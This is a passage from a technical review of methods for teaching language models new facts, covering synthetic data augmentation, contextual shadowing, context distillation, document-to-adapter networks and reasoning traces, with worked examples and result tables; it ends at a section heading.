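The toy model of reversals shows how large this effect could be. One training step raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a document states that Barrington directed the film and then repeats the fact in reverse. With the first version in context, the model might give her name a probability of 0.98, so $1 - p$ is 0.02. If the reversed sentence is a separate example, the probability might be 0.02, so $1 - p$ is 0.98 and the step is 49 times larger.

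Splitting sometimes lowered scores when the documents had not been augmented. A document that states each fact once has little repetition to remove, so splitting it helps less. Splitting also separates facts that belong together. Balesni and colleagues found that a model could combine two facts from the same training document but not from separate ones, which may explain part of the harm. Splitting can also isolate a sentence such as "They are also rony", which teaches very little without the sentence before it.

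### The New News data set

Nonsense words make it hard to tell how well these methods would work on realistic material. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 plausible news items by hand, 15 in each of five domains. Every item has five multiple-choice questions, each with four options, for a total of 375 questions.

| Domain | Example of a news item | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
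| Mathematics | The "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ is $(x+y) \cdot y$ | What is the addiplication of 3 and 4? |
| Coding | The NumPy library now accepts "dim" as another name for "axis" | What does this line of code, which uses "dim", print? |
| Discoveries | An astrophysicist has found an artificial signal from space | Are we alone in the universe? |
| Leaderboards | Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds | Who is the fastest man over 100 metres? |
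| Events | President Trump has launched a cryptocurrency | Is it plausible for a US president to launch one? |

Most questions include a wrong option that would seem right to someone who hasn't seen the news, such as Usain Bolt for the 100 metres. The correct addiplication is 28.

Park and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models. With the news in context, the models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered well in all five domains, while those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion often failed. In plain fine-tuning, each model learned to state the news when a user asked about its topic. The larger models then scored far below their in-context results in every domain. The gap was smaller for the smallest models because they could hardly use the news even in context.

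The researchers then had each model generate its own training data in three ways. For paraphrases, the model restated the news in different words. For implications, it wrote paragraphs about the consequences. The third method, *Self-QA*, used two conversations. In the first, the model read the news and wrote questions about it. In the second, it answered each question with the news in its context, showing its reasoning but not mentioning that it had been given the news. Only the questions and answers went into the training data. Each method produced 1,024 training conversations per news item.

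Self-QA was consistently the best of the three methods. It brought the larger models almost level with in-context learning in mathematics and coding, but gains were smaller in the other three domains. In one set of runs with the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases had little effect, while implications and Self-QA both produced large gains. The weak effect of paraphrases makes sense for a question such as "What is the addiplication of 3 and 4?", because restating a definition gives the model no practice in applying it.

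Self-QA may also have had an advantage because its training answers include step-by-step reasoning before the result, which is the format the test requires. The comparison would be fairer if the paraphrase models were also trained on some unrelated questions with worked answers. For each run, Park and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best test score. Using the final checkpoint gave the same overall pattern, except that plain fine-tuning almost always fell to zero. Guessing would score 25 percent, so those models had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

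Park and colleagues trained every size of model on questions written by every other size, to separate the quality of the data from the ability of the learner. Good results needed both a capable enough model to write the questions and a capable enough model to learn from them. A strong model trained on a weaker model's questions could still do better than the weaker model.

In most runs, fine-tuning also made the model worse at some point at answering questions with the news in its context, though longer training often reversed this. An operator who plans to train a model on documents and also supply them in the prompt should therefore retest the prompted model after training.

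### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues repeated the training but put the original news at the start of each training conversation. The paraphrases, implications and answers that followed were the same as before, but the model learned almost nothing from them. Park and colleagues call this effect *contextual shadowing*, and it occurred with all three methods and at every model size.

Their explanation is similar to the one for sentence splitting. When the conversation includes the definition of addiplication, the model can calculate 28 from its context, so training hardly changes the weights. Without the definition, the model can only predict 28 by storing something about addiplication in its weights. The same thing could happen with a textbook chapter that defines a term and then uses it throughout, if the whole chapter is a single training example.

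Shadowing can be useful when the aim is to teach a model to use its context, as when Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept claims in its prompt. An experimenter who wants the model to store a claim in its weights has to leave the source documents out of the training examples, even though the model needed them to write the inferences.

### Filtering by logic or by results

Generated text can contain mistakes, and recipes differ in how they try to remove them. Deductive closure training, the method of Akyürek and colleagues, has a model write both implications and contradictions of each seed statement. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true, then looks for the most probable set of truth values $T$ that contains no logical conflict:

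$$T^* = \underset{T \text{ consistent}}{\arg\max} \; \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is a statement and $t_j$ is its truth value. Suppose the model gives a seed a 0.6 probability of being true, an implication of the seed 0.2 and a contradiction of it 0.9. The seed looks true by itself. But if it is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives $0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.012$. If the seed and the implication are false and the contradiction is true, the result is $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.288$, so the method marks the seed as false.

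This works only if the model already knows something about the subject. For new facts, Akyürek and colleagues assume the seed is true and discard statements that conflict with it. As an optional second check, they ask the model whether each generated sentence really follows from, or contradicts, the seed. In a sample of 100 sentences generated from ordinary factual claims, 74 were valid. The second check removed 20 of the 26 invalid sentences but also 47 of the 74 valid ones, leaving 33 sentences, of which 27 were valid.

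Training Llama-2-7B on the generated implications helped most with reversing facts about parents and children. After training on statements that name a celebrity's mother or father, the model named the child 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Reversals involving descriptions improved much less, from 3.7 to 10.7 percent in one direction and 3.0 to 15.7 percent in the other.

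Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, select generated text by its effect on the trained model rather than by its logic. In their method, SEAL, a model writes several sets of implications for a passage, and a separate copy of the model trains on each set. The set whose copy answers the most questions about the passage correctly becomes a training example for writing implications. The table shows the percentage of questions about new passages that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without the passages in its prompt, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

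| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Changing the prompt helped more than this training did. Asking the original model for a long list of implications gave 49.3 percent for single passages, and asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4 percent. Two rounds of SEAL then raised the rewriting prompt's score to 55.6 percent. Each round required 750 short training runs, and the method needs a set of questions for every passage. Because it rewards correct answers to those questions, it cannot detect a false inference that none of them tests. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

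In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that prompts matter a great deal. They generated large amounts of text with a small set of carefully designed prompts and outperformed several more elaborate methods. Generators trained by reinforcement learning did well with small amounts of data, but their output became less varied as the amount grew.

### Scaling up, or generating very little

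Variety matters because a model seems to need many versions of a fact to learn it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) puts the number at hundreds to thousands, while a small collection of documents may state a fact only once. Its method, EntiGraph, extracts entities such as people and places from a document, then has GPT-4 write about the relations between them. This turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. Accuracy on questions about the documents rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of generated text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on all 455 million tokens gave 80 percent of the improvement that came from having the documents available when answering. Training on repeated rephrasings of the documents soon stopped improving accuracy.

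The opposite approach is to generate almost no data. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) first had models memorise pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley", the token, and "Cody Ross". They then trained the models on questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" for some of the pairs. The models learned what the token stood for and could answer the same question about the remaining pairs, including when it was reworded or translated. In one test, models trained on one pair and one question reached 75 percent accuracy on new wordings.

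Wu and colleagues report that this method beats both ordinary fine-tuning and in-context learning. The advantage over in-context learning was in recalling facts under new wordings, and they tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Park and colleagues found that models of this size use their context poorly. In-context learning did much better when the question required an inference, answering 100 percent of reversals and 95 percent of two-hop questions, compared with 26 and 36 percent for memorising first.

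### Beating retrieval in 2026

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result so far. They compared augmented training with retrieving relevant passages for each question. Their main test has 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 documents, mostly fictional stories. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million generated tokens, about 400 times the length of the original documents.

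Rephrasing, generated questions, EntiGraph, and a method that varies its own rewriting strategies all levelled off below retrieval. An equal mix of questions and rewritten documents did not level off, and reached 67.0 percent accuracy, about 1.7 points above retrieval. Telling the generator to focus each rewritten document on a particular question made the text more varied and widened the lead. Across two models and three sets of documents, including medical and financial ones, the full recipe beat retrieval in five of six cases.

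Training on questions and training on documents seem to teach the model different things. Training on the rewritten stories plus questions about unrelated medical records worked better than training on the stories alone, so the questions must partly teach the model how to recall and use what it has stored. Questions about the stories worked better still. The answers also had to include explanations, since training on short answers alone gave poor accuracy.

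Retrieval supplies only selected passages, so this result doesn't show that training beats having the full document in context. That would be a harder comparison, and the documents in the main test average 6,000 tokens, which would fit easily in a current model's context. Another serious drawback is the amount of generated text that training requires, although larger models need less. The researchers estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times the original text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times. Newer methods may need less. *DKL* (2026) reports a change of only 2.24 percent when the amount of generated data increased eightfold, while a rival method gained more than 10 percent. Han and colleagues got their best results by combining training with retrieval, which gave an average relative gain of 9.1 percent over retrieval alone.

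### Signs that augmentation has gone wrong

A model can score higher on a test even when some of the inferences it was trained on are false. When Akyürek and colleagues gave their model the invented fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, it wrote that Billups was born in Finland. Only about a third of the inferences in that experiment strictly followed from the facts. The prompt whose inferences were less often plausible (69 percent, compared with 78) still led to much better test scores, because its inferences used more background knowledge and the test covered only the expected consequences. A tester should also ask about things that seem likely but don't follow, such as whether Barrington lives in Velmore, and compare the answers with those of a model trained only on the original documents.

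Another problem is that the generated text can contain the test questions or their answers. Augmentation is meant to cover likely questions, but a correct answer then shows only that the model can recall a sentence. Akyürek and colleagues used a general prompt because one designed for reversals could easily have reproduced the whole test. The general prompt still produced reversals of 22 percent of the statements about parents. The tester can search the generated text for each test answer and report separate scores for the questions that the text already answers.

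Leaving some facts out of the augmentation is also useful as a test. If the model improves only on the augmented facts, it has stored more sentences but has not become better at drawing inferences from its weights. Wu and colleagues' model reached 26 percent on reversals of facts it had never practised in reverse, so some transfer is possible. However, Chaudhry and colleagues found that augmentation did not carry over to a second data set. Without such transfer, each new document needs its own inferences, including those that connect it with earlier ones. The 2,200 documents about the nonsense hierarchy already form more than 2.4 million pairs, too many to check one by one.

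## Training a model to answer as if the context were present

Augmentation trains a model on text it wrote with the documents in its context, while *context distillation* trains it on the probabilities it computed with the documents in its context. One copy of the model, the *teacher*, gets a question with the document in its context. Another copy, the *student*, gets the same question without the document, and training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's. A student that matched the teacher on every possible question would make all the same inferences without the document, including reversals and deductions. In practice, the student learns to match the teacher on a limited set of training questions, and what it will infer beyond those is much less certain.

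### One question about the film

Suppose the context is the sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". One round of training then has five steps:

1. A model writes a question about the context, such as "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"
2. The teacher or the student writes an answer.
3. The teacher reads the context, the question and the answer, and computes a probability distribution for each token of the answer.
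4. The student reads only the question and the answer, and computes its own distributions.
5. The training algorithm changes the student's weights to bring its distributions closer to the teacher's.

Where the name begins, the teacher might give "Daphne" a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.001, so the update is large. Where the context doesn't help predict the next word, the two distributions are almost the same, so the weights hardly change.

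Self-QA, the best of the three methods tested on the invented news items, comes close to this. It trains a model on answers written with the news in context, but only on the words that were sampled. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers, the student needs many samples to learn those proportions, whereas training on the full distribution provides them directly.

### Forward and reverse divergence

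The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and swapping them changes the result. With $T$ for the teacher's distribution and $S$ for the student's, the *forward* loss is $\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S)$ and the *reverse* loss is $\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T)$. Suppose there are two possible answers, to which the teacher gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the student 0.5 each. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the losses are

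$$\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The choice matters most when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.495 each to "Daphne Barrington" and "Barrington", and 0.01 to a wrong name. One student nearly always answers with the full name, and another spreads its probability evenly across all three answers.

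| Student's probabilities | Forward loss | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The forward loss heavily penalises a student for assigning low probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher, so it favours the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though that student gives the wrong name a third of the time. The reverse loss penalises a student for producing answers that are unlikely under the teacher, so it favours the student that concentrates its probability on one good answer.

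The reverse loss is weak at teaching new facts because it weights each answer by the student's own probability, so an answer the student almost never produces has little influence on the gradient. If the teacher assigns the right name a probability of 0.9 and the student assigns it 0.001, with a single wrong name taking the rest, a forward step raises the right name's score about 100 times as much as a reverse step with the same learning rate. The reverse loss is therefore better suited to changing how a model chooses among answers it already produces than to teaching it a new name.

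### Whose answers the student trains on

Distillation is *off-policy* when the teacher generates the training answers and *on-policy* when the student does. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) defines the two terms only by this difference, although on-policy methods usually also use the reverse loss.

A student trained on the teacher's answers learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can therefore leave it continuing text unlike anything in its training data. On-policy training instead uses answers the student generates. If the student writes "Marcus" where the teacher would write "Daphne", this training lowers the probability of "Marcus" and also trains the student on what the teacher would write after that mistake. The drawback is that the student has to generate new answers throughout training.

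### From a system prompt to new facts

The earliest version of this method used existing text rather than text generated by a model. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted to build a prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant into a model's weights. They put the prompt in front of text that was half ordinary pretraining data and half Stack Exchange questions. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model on this text and stored its 50 highest probabilities for each token, then trained models of several sizes to match these probabilities without the prompt.

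Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. On ten language tasks, a model with 11 billion parameters scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L with the instructions in its context and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them. Distilling eight examples of turning questions into database queries worked 9 percent better than fine-tuning directly on them. So distillation can train into a model's weights part of what it gains from examples in context, even when ordinary fine-tuning on those examples doesn't.

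*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of training to teach a model facts, using one-sentence definitions of things too recent for it to know. For each definition, a language model wrote five continuations that mentioned the new thing by name. The teacher had the definition in its context before each continuation, while the student had only the continuation, and the forward loss covered only the tokens after the name. One test checked simple inferences, such as whether a model trained with a definition of *Dracula* as a horror series would complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared" rather than "athletic".

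A harder test used sentences from Wikipedia about things that first appeared in 2022. The table gives the models' perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the missing words, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 28.9 | 8.9 |
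| Distillation | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition in context | 21.9 | 7.2 |

Distillation recovered about 60 percent of the benefit of having the definition in context. Fine-tuning on the same continuations did much worse, so the gain didn't come just from having more text. Distillation was less successful with false claims about familiar things, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. GPT2-XL, another small model, accepted 79 percent of these claims after distillation and 100 percent after fine-tuning. Both kinds of training made its answers about related subjects worse.

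In a later version, *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) trains an adapter for each document so that the student matches the teacher's activations as well as its output. This gives every layer a direct training signal.

### On-policy distillation of lessons and prompts

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, applied the reverse loss to the student's own answers. To make some of their contexts, a model attempted 30 earlier problems, wrote general advice after each one without seeing the correct answer, and joined the advice together. Putting the raw attempts in the context lowered the model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.1 to 70.5 percent, while the advice raised it to 77.4 percent. The other contexts were system prompts optimised for medical questions and for recognising harmful messages.

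The subjects also included two text games: Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target. The baselines were the model without the context, the model with it, and ordinary distillation on the teacher's answers with the forward loss. For the maths and game contexts, the table uses the lessons that had worked best on separate problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers or games won.

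| Task | Student | No context | In context | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
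| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy distillation beat off-policy distillation in eight of nine cases. The two methods differ in both the source of the answers and the direction of the loss, so this is good evidence that the combination helps, but the comparison can't separate the two effects. Most of the leads are also small. With 128 test games, the differences are four games on Frozen Lake and three on Sokoban.

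More surprisingly, the students beat the model that was given the context. During distillation, the students practised on many problems that the prompted model never saw. In the maths and game runs, Ye and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the highest test score, an advantage that a prompted model can't have. The results therefore don't show that knowledge works better in the weights than in the context.

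Training can become unstable if the teacher changes along with the student. The Sokoban score was 18.8 percent when one continually updated model served as both, compared with 53.9 percent with a frozen teacher. Using a moving average of the student's weights as the teacher can reduce this instability. A larger teacher can help a smaller student when the context itself doesn't. Placing lessons from Qwen3-8B in the contexts of smaller Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy, but distilling from Qwen3-8B with the same lessons raised it.

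### Cartridges

Distillation can leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a small replacement for the cache of keys and values that a model stores when it reads a document. They start with the keys and values from the document's first few hundred or thousand tokens, then use gradient descent to adjust only these stored numbers. An operator can then load the finished *cartridge* in place of the document's ordinary cache.

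The model generates training data by holding short conversations with itself, each about one chunk of the document that is 512 to 4,096 tokens long. To vary the conversations, they open with five general kinds of request, including requests for summaries, questions and creative uses of the material. The teacher has the chunk in its context, the student has the cartridge, and the loss is the forward divergence between their predictions.

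On documents of 100,000 tokens or more, cartridges matched in-context learning with 38.6 times less memory on average, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Llama-3.1-8B can read 128,000 tokens at once, but a cartridge trained from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, gave better translations than putting the textbook's first 130,000 tokens in the context.

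The experiments also show that both the training data and the training objective matter. Training a cartridge to predict the document's own text let the model recite it almost perfectly, but the model did badly on other kinds of request. Replacing ordinary next-token training with distillation on the same generated conversations raised the Kalamang translation score from 24.9 to 33.5. Using five kinds of opening request instead of one raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0. The extra variety made no clear difference on questions about scientific papers, which needed less reasoning.

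Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about half an hour on eight H100 processors, so it makes sense only for a document that many people will ask about. Eyuboglu and colleagues also combined two separately trained cartridges, each for a different company's annual report. The model answered questions that needed both reports better with the combined cartridges than with either one alone.

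### Adapters in a single pass

Half an hour per document is too slow for a chatbot that has to absorb a file during a conversation. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) had already proposed a way round this, which is to train one network to predict the result of distillation for any prompt. Several groups now do this for whole documents. Their networks read a document $c$ once and output a low-rank adapter $H_\phi(c)$, and training looks for the network weights $\phi$ that minimise

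$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x,\,a}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(a \mid c, x) \,\big\|\, P_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(a \mid x)\big)$$

over a large collection of documents, questions $x$ and answers $a$. The language model's own weights $\theta$ stay fixed. All the slow training happens once, before anyone supplies the document of interest.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on about 3.2 million documents, mostly with ten generated questions each. They used 100 SQuAD items to compare it with distilling each document separately. Each score is a percentage of the model's score with the passage in its context.

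| Method | Score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 50.6 | 129 seconds |
| Distillation with 50 generated questions | 60.1 | 312 seconds |
| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65.0 | 631 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6 | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8 | 9 seconds |

Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the network learned from millions of documents what people tend to ask, and so approximates the result of distillation with far more questions than anyone could generate for one passage. They expect ordinary distillation to outperform the network when given hundreds or thousands of questions. On one set of long documents, distillation already does so with 25 generated questions, scoring 52.8 percent compared with about 48 for Doc-to-LoRA.

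*SHINE* (2026) trains its network first to reproduce documents and then to answer questions about them. A newer system, CLIK, comes from Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*. Doc-to-LoRA produces the adapter for each layer separately, whereas CLIK's network works on all the parts together and lets them influence one another. Removing this interaction cut its average score from 30.0 to 11.4. Zhong and colleagues retrained the other two networks on their own data for Qwen3-4B. These are F1 scores when the question asked for a short answer:

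| Questions | No document | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK | Document in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| DROP | 7.6 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 37.1 |
| ROPES | 35.6 | 12.1 | 34.4 | 49.4 | 57.1 |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 65.2 |
| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.5 | 10.2 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 47.5 |

F1 penalizes extra words, which accounts for much of Doc-to-LoRA's low score. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79 percent of the correct words, close to CLIK's 82 percent, but they also contained many other words. Tests with invented details show more clearly what the adapters store. Zhong and colleagues made pairs of passages that were identical except for one made-up name or date, then asked the same question with the adapter for each passage. CLIK answered both correctly for 56 percent of the pairs, SHINE for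 35 percent and Doc-to-LoRA for 23 percent. With the passages in context, the model answered both correctly for 89 percent.

The adapter's main advantage over a cached document is its size. For a 2,048-token document, the adapter takes up about a seventh of the memory, and the model answers a new question about as fast with either. An operator with many documents still has to store many adapters. In *Latent Merger* (November 2026), Yang, Kang and colleagues found that adapters from these networks resemble one another across documents far more than fine-tuned adapters do. Combining the networks' intermediate results worked better than combining finished adapters.

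### Inferences that no training question asks for

The gap in the SQuAD table between 65.0 percent with 100 generated questions and 98.8 with the test question itself is a warning about all these methods. The teacher can answer anything that follows from the context, but the student learns only from the questions that someone puts to both of them. In the toy model of the reversal curse, one forward step on a question $x$ changes the matrix by

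$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_y \big(T(y \mid x) - S(y \mid x)\big)\, u_y\, v_x^{\top}$$

Like ordinary fine-tuning, this training changes only what the model does with the input $v_x$. If every training question names Barrington and asks for her film, the student's answer to "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" doesn't change, even though the teacher would answer correctly.

Real models share more between questions than the toy model does. When Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the continuations with unrelated sentences that had the new name put in front, distillation still lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity by 4.3, compared with 5.7 for the proper continuations. The teacher's probabilities reflected some of the definition even on irrelevant text. However, the test sentences also began with the new name, so this isn't evidence that reversals would transfer.

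A student can also learn to change its answers in response to the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform one of four tasks according to a number in the prompt, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. At first, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student was 68 percent accurate with the right number and 61 percent accurate with a wrong one, because it had learned to recognise the inputs and ignore the number. When they mixed the inputs, accuracy was 70 percent with the right number and fell to 16 percent with a wrong one, as it should.

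Splitting a document into chunks creates another gap, because the teacher can't connect two facts that never appear together in its context. Local prompts create the same gap in augmentation. For some training questions, the teacher therefore needs both facts in its context.

The test should separate questions that the document answers directly from those that need an inference, and report how much of the context's benefit the student keeps on each kind. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, CLIK recovered 56 percent of the gain from having the document in context. On the three multi-hop sets at the bottom of the table, it recovered between 18 and 43 percent. A tester can check whether a student goes beyond its training questions by leaving a whole type out of training, such as every question that requires identifying a film's director, and using it only in the test.

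### Damage to other abilities

Distillation can also change answers that have nothing to do with the context. Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA either a book chapter or the sentence "You are a useful assistant", then asked unrelated questions from SQuAD. The model scored 0.096 with the adapter made from the assistant sentence, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its context instead. Ordinary distillation did not cause this drop. Doc-to-LoRA's network was trained only on questions about the document it was given, so it probably learned to treat every question as if it were about that document. CLIK kept 96 percent of the base model's accuracy on general knowledge, so the damage isn't inevitable.

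Where training stores the information also affects how much accuracy the model loses on other tasks. As Eyuboglu and colleagues enlarged a low-rank adapter for the Kalamang textbook, accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent. With cartridges of similar size, it fell only to 54.3 percent. On-policy training may also reduce the loss. When Ye and colleagues distilled a safety prompt into a 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on medical questions was about 4 points higher with on-policy than with off-policy training.

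### Putting the context back

An operator may leave a system prompt in place after distilling it, or a user may paste in a document that the model has already learned. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that giving a model context it has already learned often makes its answers worse. They ran on-policy distillation in 14 configurations and tested each student with and without the original context. They define *harm* as the share of questions answered correctly without the context that the student gets wrong with it. The last column gives the harm after their proposed remedy. All figures are percentages.

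| Task and student | Correct without context | Correct with context | Harm | Harm after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Medical, Qwen3-8B | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
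| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Safety, Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 77.4 | 78.4 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

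Wang and colleagues class eight of the 14 cases as ones where restoring the context does real harm. In the other six, the context either still helps, which suggests that the student hadn't fully absorbed it, or makes little difference. The most striking prompt result is for Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. Before distillation, the system prompt raised the model's accuracy from 60.0 to 73.2 percent. Afterwards, the same prompt lowered it from 74.8 to 65.3 percent, so with the prompt, the distilled model was less accurate than the original.

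This can happen because the loss compares the student with the teacher only when the student lacks the context. It does not constrain how the trained student behaves with the context present.

Some of the harm figures need a control for chance. On the medical and safety questions, the models always gave their most probable answer, so any change came from the context. On the games and maths problems, they sampled their answers at random, so some right answers would have become wrong even with an identical prompt. Qwen3-1.7B was equally accurate on maths with and without the context, so much of its 15.9 percent harm may be chance. Testing the models twice without the context would show how much. The drops in overall Sokoban scores are harder to attribute to chance, although each configuration had only one training run.

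The remedy, *no-context anchoring*, adds a term to the distillation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{P}_\theta(a \mid x) \,\big\|\, P_\theta(a \mid c, x)\big)$$

The bar means that training treats the student's answer without the context as a fixed target and changes only its answer with the context. In most configurations $\beta$ was 0.5. The term reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, with an average reduction of 7.2 points across all 14, and usually left accuracy without the context the same or slightly higher. Wang and colleagues also tried matching the student to the teacher both with and without the context, which seems a more obvious solution. In the one model they tried it on, accuracy with the context collapsed early in training and recovered only slowly.

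Anchoring assumes that the student has nothing more to gain from the context. This was false for Qwen3-1.7B on Frozen Lake, where anchoring cut the model's success with the context from 86.5 to 70.1 percent. Long documents can also remain useful after distillation. Charakorn and colleagues found that on two of their long-document sets, a model with both the adapter and the document did slightly better than the original model with only the document.

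Wang and colleagues put the same context the student had trained on back in the prompt, but in practice the context may have changed since training. A model that has learned to give the same answer with or without last month's price list might also ignore this month's. The operator can check by changing a few prices in the list and asking the model for them.

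## Reasoning over stored facts before answering

Augmentation and context distillation require someone to anticipate before training what users will ask. Another approach is to train the model on the plain documents and have it make inferences when a question arrives. The model first writes out relevant facts from its weights in a *reasoning trace*, then answers with those facts in its context. A model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained to do this came close to in-context learning on syllogisms but stayed far behind on strict reversals.

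### How stored facts get into the context

Suppose a user asks which prize Daphne Barrington's film won, and the model learned the film's title and its prize from separate documents. The model can first write the title, which it learned to produce after her name, and then use the title to recall the prize. Each step repeats something the model did in training.

If $c$ is a possible trace, the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is

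$$P_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_c P_\theta(c \mid x)\, P_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes that trace given only the question. The second is the chance that it answers correctly with the trace in context, which is usually high if the trace contains the right facts. If the model writes both facts correctly 80 percent of the time and then answers correctly 95 percent of the time, it gets at least 76 percent of such questions right.

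Balesni and colleagues' models could already combine two new facts by writing out the steps. Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether training could improve this ability and whether the improvement would carry over to facts outside that training.

### Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason

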